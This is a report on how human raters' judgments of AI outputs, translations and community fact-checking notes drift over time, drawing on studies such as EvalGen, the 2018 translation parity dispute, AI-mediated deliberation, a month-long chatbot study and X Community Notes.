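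On average, 2.8 of the six AI ideas appeared in both rounds and could also have served as anchors. The AI ideas that appeared in only one round improved by 0.57 points, but the overall rise was only 0.29, so the repeated ideas must have scored about the same both times. That suggests little drift and a real improvement, the opposite of the published conclusion. This calculation is rough because the number of repeated ideas varied between people. The tuned system may also have kept ideas that had scored well partly by luck, and such scores tend to fall the second time.

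#### Why both figures belong in a report

The raw and corrected figures measure different things. In the chatbot example, the raw figure of 66% measures how people react to the chatbot now. About a third of its replies fail to satisfy them, even though they would have been happier by last year's standard. The corrected figure of 78% uses that earlier standard and shows that the update probably helped.

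Chen and colleagues recommend publishing both the raw and corrected figures, because a developer who saw only the raw figure might withdraw a better model, while one who saw only the corrected figure might miss that users now need more than they did. They also note that a measure of current satisfaction should not be corrected for drift if people's needs have really risen. A report should also give the anchors' own results, so that readers can judge the size of the correction and redo it without an anchor they distrust.

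Changes in raters' standards also matter when developers reuse old ratings for training. If a dataset mixes "acceptable" labels from 2023 and 2024, a reward model trained on it learns two different standards as if they were one. Developers who keep the date of each rating can correct or drop the older labels. Preferences seem to change less over time, at least on Arena in 2024, when voters' choices between two replies stayed steady while they became less willing to accept either one.

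## Other cases in which agreed judgments changed

The votes on Arena suggest that people became harsher on models that had not changed. Agreed judgments have also shifted in other settings, including machine translation and fact-checking notes on X. In some cases, people changed their minds about the same item. In others, different people rated the item, the raters saw more of it, or someone had rewritten it. A chart of the ratings over time could look the same in all these cases.

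### Criteria that change during grading

People may not know what they want from a model until they have seen what it produces. In *Who Validates the Validators?*, Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues (2024) watched nine professionals who work with language models use a tool called EvalGen. A model had picked out the names mentioned in 100 tweets. The participants marked some of the model's outputs as good or bad and chose criteria, which the tool turned into automatic checks.

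Five of the nine participants wanted to add criteria when they saw new kinds of bad output, and the same five reinterpreted existing criteria. Two of them at first rejected any output that included something other than a proper noun, but after seeing more outputs, they wanted to accept those in which most entries were proper nouns. Several participants changed earlier grades. Another twice marked an output as bad only to stay consistent with earlier grades. Shankar and colleagues call the change in standards "criteria drift".

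Ratings from the start and end of a single afternoon may therefore follow different standards. If everyone sees the items in the same order, the shift in standards can look like a change in quality. New criteria can also divide raters. When a tweet contained "#Nike", one participant wanted the model to leave out the name, while another wanted it to keep "Nike" and drop the "#".

The study shows that criteria change during grading, but not how much. It doesn't report how many grades changed, and nobody regraded the outputs without access to their first grades, so some of the changes may be ordinary inconsistency. The participants also worked alone, so they had no shared judgment to change.

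In the later Duke University study of research ideas by Zhang and colleagues, 63 researchers scored each idea overall and on eight dimensions, such as originality and clarity. The team estimated how much each dimension counted towards the overall score and found no significant change in these weights between the two rounds. The scores themselves were much less stable. For the unchanged idea, the ICC between a person's two overall scores was 0.59, and weighted kappa for the separate dimensions ranged from 0.28 for clarity to 0.63 for acceptability. One person's overall score had to change by about 4.4 points out of 10 before the change was unlikely to be due to inconsistent scoring.

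These results don't contradict the EvalGen study, because the Duke form fixed the eight dimensions in advance and didn't allow people to add others. With 63 people, moderate changes in the weights could also have gone unnoticed.

It is sensible to have raters grade a practice batch before they settle the criteria, and to regrade or discard that batch afterwards. One EvalGen participant thought the tool should make everyone look at 20 outputs first.

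### The 2018 translation verdict

In 2018, Hassan and colleagues at Microsoft reported that their system's translations of Chinese news into English were "at human parity" with those of professional translators. Later that year, two other teams re-examined the same translations and disputed the finding.

*Has Machine Translation Achieved Human Parity?* (2018) asked whether the original raters had missed differences because they did not see the rest of the document. A sentence can read well alone and still clash with the one before it, for example by spelling someone's name differently.

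*A Set of Recommendations for Assessing Human-Machine Parity in Language Translation* (2020) describes a test of this idea. Professional translators compared the human and machine versions without knowing which was which, and could call a tie. They saw either single sentences or whole documents. The researchers also included deliberately spoiled translations to catch careless raters. In 200 judgments of how well whole documents conveyed the original meaning, the translators preferred the human version 52% of the time and the machine version 37%, with 11% ties. They were more favourable to the machine version when they saw only single sentences.

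Excluding ties, the human version won 104 of 178 comparisons, or 58%. If the judgments were independent, a result this lopsided would occur by chance about 3% of the time. This is good evidence of a difference, but the translators were far from unanimous.

*Attaining the Unattainable?* (2018) examined two further explanations, the original language of the articles and the expertise of the raters. Some of the Chinese articles were themselves translations, which may be easier to translate than texts written in Chinese. For texts originally written in Chinese, the human translations were significantly better than the machine translations, even in Microsoft's own ratings. Professional translators agreed with each other more than non-experts did, and they saw a wider gap between the human and machine translations.

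The new verdict therefore came from different raters, who saw more context and a different selection of texts. The verdict could have changed without anyone changing their mind. The first verdict may have accurately recorded what its raters thought of the sentences they saw.

The dispute concerns one system from 2018, so it can't show how today's models compare with professional translators. The recommendations that came out of it are still relevant to how researchers test translations. Riley and colleagues' 2024 study of translation rankings, for example, relied on professional translators who marked errors in documents. Anyone who claims parity today should state who the raters were, how much of each text they saw and what language the text was first written in.

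### Positions before and after a discussion

Two studies by Google DeepMind and its collaborators used a language model to help groups find a position they could share, whereas most rating projects try to keep raters from influencing each other.

The earlier study is *Fine-tuning language models to find agreement among humans with diverse preferences* (Bakker, Chadwick and colleagues, 2022). Groups of four or five people in the United Kingdom wrote their opinions on questions such as whether to lower speed limits. The model then wrote statements for the group, and each person rated their agreement with each statement from 1 to 7. People preferred the model's statements to the best opinion written by a group member more than 65% of the time. When the researchers secretly withheld some members' opinions from the model, those members were more likely to reject the resulting statement. The researchers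 recorded people's own positions only at the start, to measure initial disagreement, so the results show whether people endorsed a statement but not whether their views changed.

In *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (Tessler, Bakker and colleagues, 2024), groups of about five people discussed three questions in an hour. They wrote opinions, rated the model's statements, criticised the winning one and then rated revised versions. In the three main sets of groups, people preferred the revised statement to the first one 64% to 68% of the time. The text had changed, so this is not drift. But people also rated a fixed sentence, such as "Taxes are too high", before and after the session, and those ratings changed.

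The researchers measured agreement as the difference between the percentages of a group on each side, so a 3–2 split scores 20 points and a 4–1 split scores 60. Average agreement rose by 6 to 9 points in the three sets of groups, which included 1,692 people. If nobody is neutral, one person moving from the minority to the majority in a group of five adds 40 points, so a rise of 8 points is equivalent to one such move for every five discussions. In the first set, the share of unanimous groups rose from 22.8% to 38.6%.

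Another 372 people rated each other's opinions instead of statements by the model, and their agreement did not change. This suggests that reading other people's views is not enough to produce the effect. But the researchers recruited these people separately, so the comparison is weaker than one with random assignment. The effect may also not depend on AI, because views converged similarly in rounds where a human mediator had written the more popular statement.

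Like any agreement figure, this one can fail to show a reversal of opinion, but Tessler and colleagues also report the direction of change. Among discussions that began with a disagreement, the majority grew in 29–32% and the minority grew in 20–26%. They also ran a virtual citizens' assembly with 200 people chosen to represent the UK population, in which every group discussed the same nine questions. Support for reducing the number of people in prison rose from 60% to 75%, while views on Brexit did not change.

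People gave their second rating right after the session, so nobody knows whether their new positions lasted. Finding out would require asking the same people again. Some people may also have felt obliged to report a view that matched a statement they had just endorsed. The data are public, as *Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation?* (2026) notes, so other researchers can count how many people switched sides in each direction.

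Projects that let raters discuss difficult items should expect agreement to rise for similar reasons. They should keep the ratings from before the discussion, because only those show how much raters agreed independently.

### Four weeks with the same chatbot

People who rate chatbots usually see each one for a few minutes. In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) studied longer use. They made five versions of a Llama model, ranging from cold and formal to very warm and eager to build a relationship, and assigned each of 2,028 British adults to one at random. Participants talked to their version for 5 to 10 minutes every weekday for four weeks. After each conversation, they scored it from 0 to 100 for how engaging, likeable and helpful it was.

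In the first session, the warm versions scored 11 points higher than the cold ones for being engaging. By the twentieth, the gap had shrunk to 4 points. Scores for the warm versions fell by 0.17 points per session, and scores for the cold ones rose by 0.19. For helpfulness, there was almost no gap, and it did not change significantly over the month.

A test with one conversation per person would therefore have overestimated how much people like warmth in the long run. This matters for training because developers usually collect preferences from single conversations.

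Random assignment helps control for changes in how people rate, much as anchor items do in other studies. If people become more critical with practice or start to use the scale differently, this should affect the warm and cold versions about equally and leave the gap unchanged. But participants had new conversations each time with the same model, and they may have tired of the warm versions because the jokes and compliments became repetitive, not because their taste in chatbots had changed. Asking people at the end of the month to re-rate saved conversations from the first day would help separate these explanations. The study also used a much smaller model than the leading ones, and about 11% of participants did not finish.

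The direction of the change also depended on the question. Kirk and colleagues asked every week how sad people felt when their conversations ended. This sadness rose by about 2 points a week on average, mostly in the last week, when people were about to lose access. For 23% of participants, attachment to the chatbot grew while enjoyment of it fell. In a survey only about enjoyment, these people would appear to be losing interest in the chatbot, but they would appear to be gaining it in a survey only about whether they would miss the chatbot.

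### Notes that lose their "helpful" status

A community note on X can lose its "helpful" status within a day, because the scoring model runs again as ratings arrive and X hides a note whose score falls too low. *Consensus Stability of Community Notes on X* (Chuai, Lenzini and Pröllochs, 2026) examined 437,396 notes from late 2022 to mid-2024. X displayed 43,782 of them, and 13,202 of those (30.2%) later lost their "helpful" status.

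This study uses data from an earlier paper, *Community-based fact-checking reduces the spread of misleading posts on social media* (2024), which called the status of helpful notes "highly stable" and reported that no note had gone from "helpful" to "not helpful". But a note that goes back to "needs more ratings" also disappears from public view, so how stable the record looks depends on which changes are counted.

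A note's helpful status has consequences even when it is temporary. *Community notes reduce engagement with and diffusion of false information online* (2025) followed 6,757 posts for 48 hours after each first had a helpful note, and 20.6% of them had a note that later lost that status. The median time to losing it was 15.5 hours. Most viewers had already seen the post by then, and 66% of the views of these posts came while the note was displayed.

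#### Why notes disappear

Displaying a note attracts new raters. Chuai and colleagues found that the number of ratings jumped by 39% as soon as a note appeared, and by 90% for notes that later disappeared. Most of the new ratings were favourable, but people whose rating history differed sharply from the note writer's became more negative. Their ratings matter because the scoring model is designed to favour notes that such people also support. This group supplied only 8% of the ratings in the four hours before and after display, but when the researchers removed its later ratings and ran the scoring model again, the scores of the notes that had disappeared rose the most. The researchers conclude that polarised rating is a more likely explanation for the disappearances than poor notes.

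The evidence for this conclusion is weaker than it looks. Removing any group that gives low ratings will raise a note's score, whether the group is biased or has spotted a real fault. The researchers also used the whole dataset to work out who disagreed with whom, so the later ratings helped determine who belonged to the hostile group. They acknowledge that they can't distinguish between personal bias, partisan disagreement and organised manipulation.

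Chance must also explain some of the losses. X recalculates scores every hour, and a note has to pass the threshold only once to count as displayed. A note that would settle just below the threshold after 500 ratings may pass it after 20 and then fall back below it, even if nobody changes their mind. The lost notes had lower scores than the stable ones, which is consistent with this explanation.

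Later stability may also be misleading. According to *COMMUNITYNOTES* (2025), the scoring process stabilises the status of notes once they are more than two weeks old, so a note that is still "helpful" a year later may have kept its status because of this rule rather than continued support.

#### Notes by AI writers

Status records are harder to interpret for AI-written notes because some are deleted before they can reach "not helpful" status. The AI writer that Miller and colleagues describe checks its notes' ratings every minute and can delete a note after only three ratings if it predicts with high confidence that the note will fail. This reduces the number of notes that reach "not helpful" without changing anyone's opinion. The team therefore also reports a combined figure for deleted and "not helpful" notes, which allows a fairer comparison with human writers.

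Miller and colleagues recorded the status of notes on 30 June 2026. The notes were written between 2 and 29 June, so the newest had been up for about a day. Some notes will have gained or lost "helpful" status since then. The 30.2% loss rate is a poor guide to how many, because it comes from a period before X allowed AI writers.

Changes in ratings as a note ages could also distort comparisons between AI and human notes, since the AI notes usually came later. Li and Bakker checked this by adding the time between a note's creation and each rating to their model. The AI notes' advantage among neutral raters hardly changed, at 0.105 compared with 0.104 on a scale from 0 to 1.

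Since February 2026, X has also had "collaborative notes", which a language model drafts and then rewrites in response to ratings and suggestions. *How Human Feedback Shapes AI-generated Community Notes* (De, Slaughter and colleagues, 2026) studied 19,146 versions of these notes on 10,600 posts and found that notes generally became more helpful with revision, though not at every step.

The ratings here can rise because people are rating a new text, so a rise is not drift. Part of it may also be due to chance rather than better writing. The system replaces unpopular versions more readily than popular ones, and some versions are unpopular partly by bad luck, so the next version would tend to score higher even if it were no better. X gives each version its own code, and an analyst who merges ratings by post instead of by version will mistake these rewrites for changes of opinion.

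### Which of these changes are drift

The table shows how closely each case fits the definition of consensus drift.

| Case | Same item? | Same raters? | What else changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grading with EvalGen | Yes | Yes | Each person's criteria |
| Translation from Chinese | Yes, but a different selection of texts | No | Context and expertise |
| AI-mediated discussion | Yes, for the fixed sentences | Yes | What people had read and discussed |
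| Four weeks with a chatbot | Same model, new conversations | Yes | Familiarity |
| Displayed community notes | Yes | New raters joined | The mix of viewpoints |
| Collaborative notes | No | Not necessarily | The text |

The discussions fit the definition best, but the change followed an hour of deliberate persuasion and compromise, so it is little evidence of how opinions move when nobody intervenes. The chatbot study comes close to fitting the definition. Like the Arena votes, it compared fixed models on new prompts, but it has the advantage of random assignment. The EvalGen participants changed their standards individually, and it is unclear from the study whether a group would have moved in the same direction.

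When several things have changed at once, some extra ratings can separate their effects. Suppose non-experts who see single sentences find 70% of translations acceptable in spring, and professionals who see whole documents accept only 45% in autumn. The project could ask a few of the professionals to rate single sentences too. If they accept 60%, the added context accounts for 15 points of the fall, and the other 10 come from either the change of raters or drift. To find out which, the project could ask new non-experts to rate single sentences in autumn. If they still accept about 70%, the 10 points come from the change of raters. If they accept only 60%, non-experts' standards have probably risen since spring, and the 10 points are drift.
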